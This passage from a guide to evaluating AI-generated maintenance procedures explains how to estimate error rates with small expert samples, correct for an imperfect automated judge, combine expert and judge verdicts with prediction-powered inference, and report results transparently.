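The remedy for StepEval is to have people label a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's own procedures. If about 8% are faulty, a random sample of 200 would contain about 16 faulty procedures. The roughly 184 sound ones are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, but 16 faulty ones are too few to estimate sensitivity well. Planting errors can supply more faulty procedures, as long as the errors resemble the model's own mistakes.

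### How much a sample can establish

Finding no critical failures in 100 guides is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If a share p of all guides has a critical failure, the chance of drawing 100 guides without one is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of guides, so showing that fewer than 1 guide in 1,000 is dangerous would take about 3,000 guides without a dangerous error.

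This assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of faulty guides, finding no faults in 100 guides is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. Small samples with a few failures also give imprecise estimates. In the earlier example, one dangerous guide out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%.

Repeated answers to the same question add less information than answers to new questions. Topaz and colleagues classified 24,518 responses about the same 69 passages and found a fabrication rate of 55.4%. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew new sets of 69 passages at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate 10,000 times. The resulting interval runs from 50.2% to 60.5%. Treating the responses as independent would have given a margin of only 0.6 points either way, an interval about one-eighth as wide. Similarly,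 100 versions of one pump guide show how a model handles that pump but reveal little about how it handles compressors.

A corrected rate has another source of uncertainty, because the checker's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Lee and colleagues combine them. In a slightly simplified form, the standard error is

√[o(1 − o)/n + t²u(1 − u)/f + (1 − t)²v(1 − v)/s] ÷ (u + v − 1)

where o is the observed rate among n guides, t is the corrected rate, u is the sensitivity measured on f faulty guides, and v is the specificity measured on s sound ones. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

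People labelled 98 procedures as faulty and 102 as sound to validate How2Judge. If the judge then marks 40% of 7,000 guides as faulty, correcting for its mistakes gives an estimate of 35%, with a margin of about 9 points either way. Judging a million more guides would barely reduce that margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Experts could get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by reviewing 200 of the new guides themselves. If they found 35% faulty, the margin of error would be under 7 points. Lee and colleagues show that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise than direct review only if both are above about 85%. The advantage is greatest when around half the items are faulty. None of the seven judges they compared with this threshold reached it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human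 votes between pairs of answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. How2Judge and StepEval are also below this threshold.

### Combining expert reviews with automated scores

A judge that isn't accurate enough to replace experts can still make their sample go further. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Experts check a random sample, the judge scores both the sample and all the other guides, and

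estimate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' judgments, and when it is 1, the estimate is the judge's rate outside the sample the experts checked, adjusted by the difference between the experts and the judge within that sample. A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler tested, chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

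Suppose a model writes 2,200 maintenance guides, and experts check a random 200 and find 24 faulty. The judge fails 38 of those 200, of which 19 are faulty and 19 are sound, and 20% of the other 2,000.

| Method | λ | Estimated share of faulty guides | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0 | 12.0% | ±4.5 points |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 13.0% | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.42 | 12.4% | ±3.8 points |

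Giving the judge full weight is slightly worse than ignoring it, because its false alarms add more noise than its 2,000 extra verdicts remove. With the best weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 280 expert reviews. The judge therefore saves roughly 80 reviews, or 60 hours for one expert at 45 minutes each. The gain depends on the judge. In Fiedler's biology results, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by a factor of about three.

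The expert sample should come from the same batch as the guides being measured. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of faulty items from the rest. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity works despite that difference but requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and Fiedler found that they may differ between models. Random sampling from the current batch avoids both problems, which can arise when labelled guides are reused from last year's model.

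Experts need to review some of the guides that the judge passed, because reviewing only those it flagged would not show how many faults it missed. They can still review a larger share of the flagged guides if they weight each group's results by its share of the batch. Suppose the judge flags 20% of a batch, and experts find faults in 50 of 100 flagged guides and 3 of 100 that passed. The estimated share of guides with faults is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3%, or 12.4%. Pooling the 200 reviews without weighting would give 26.5%.

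All these methods assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. They can't recover an error the experts miss, so the estimate should be reported with the results of a test using planted errors.

### What a report should state

An error rate is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, version, settings and date | Rates vary between versions, and a provider may change its default settings |
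| Full prompt | Asking for at least eight references discourages a model from giving fewer |
| Tools and documents available | A model with the right manual has a different task from one working from memory |
| How the sample was chosen, and its size | Familiar articles or repeated questions can make a result look better or more precise than it is |
| Unit, severity and treatment of refusals | The same errors can produce several rates |
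| Checker, its sensitivity and specificity, and whose output it was validated on | Without these, nobody can correct the rate or judge whether a correction is safe |
| Threshold for an error | Moving one cut-off changed Naser's pooled citation rate from 41.7% to 17.4% |
| Version of the test | Scores can change when the questions do |

The last item affects even regularly updated rankings. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from its knowledge test that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed.

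According to Fiedler's checklist for judge-based results, a report should also state whether the rate is raw or corrected, name the method, and explain which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval covers. A report that compares models should also give the judge's accuracy on each one. If these figures look poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

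For the imaginary batch of 2,200 guides, a usable statement could read as follows:

"On 12 November 2026, the model wrote 2,200 pump-maintenance guides with the makers' manuals in its prompt and no web search. It declined 90 further requests. Two technicians reviewed 200 guides chosen at random and found a critical failure in 24. An estimated 12.4% of guides written have a critical failure (95% interval 8.6% to 16.2%), based on the technicians' findings combined with a model judge's verdicts on the other 2,000. In a separate test, the technicians found 16 of 20 planted critical errors, so the true rate is probably higher. The appendix contains the prompt, the model's settings, the definition of a critical failure and the judge's error rates on these guides."
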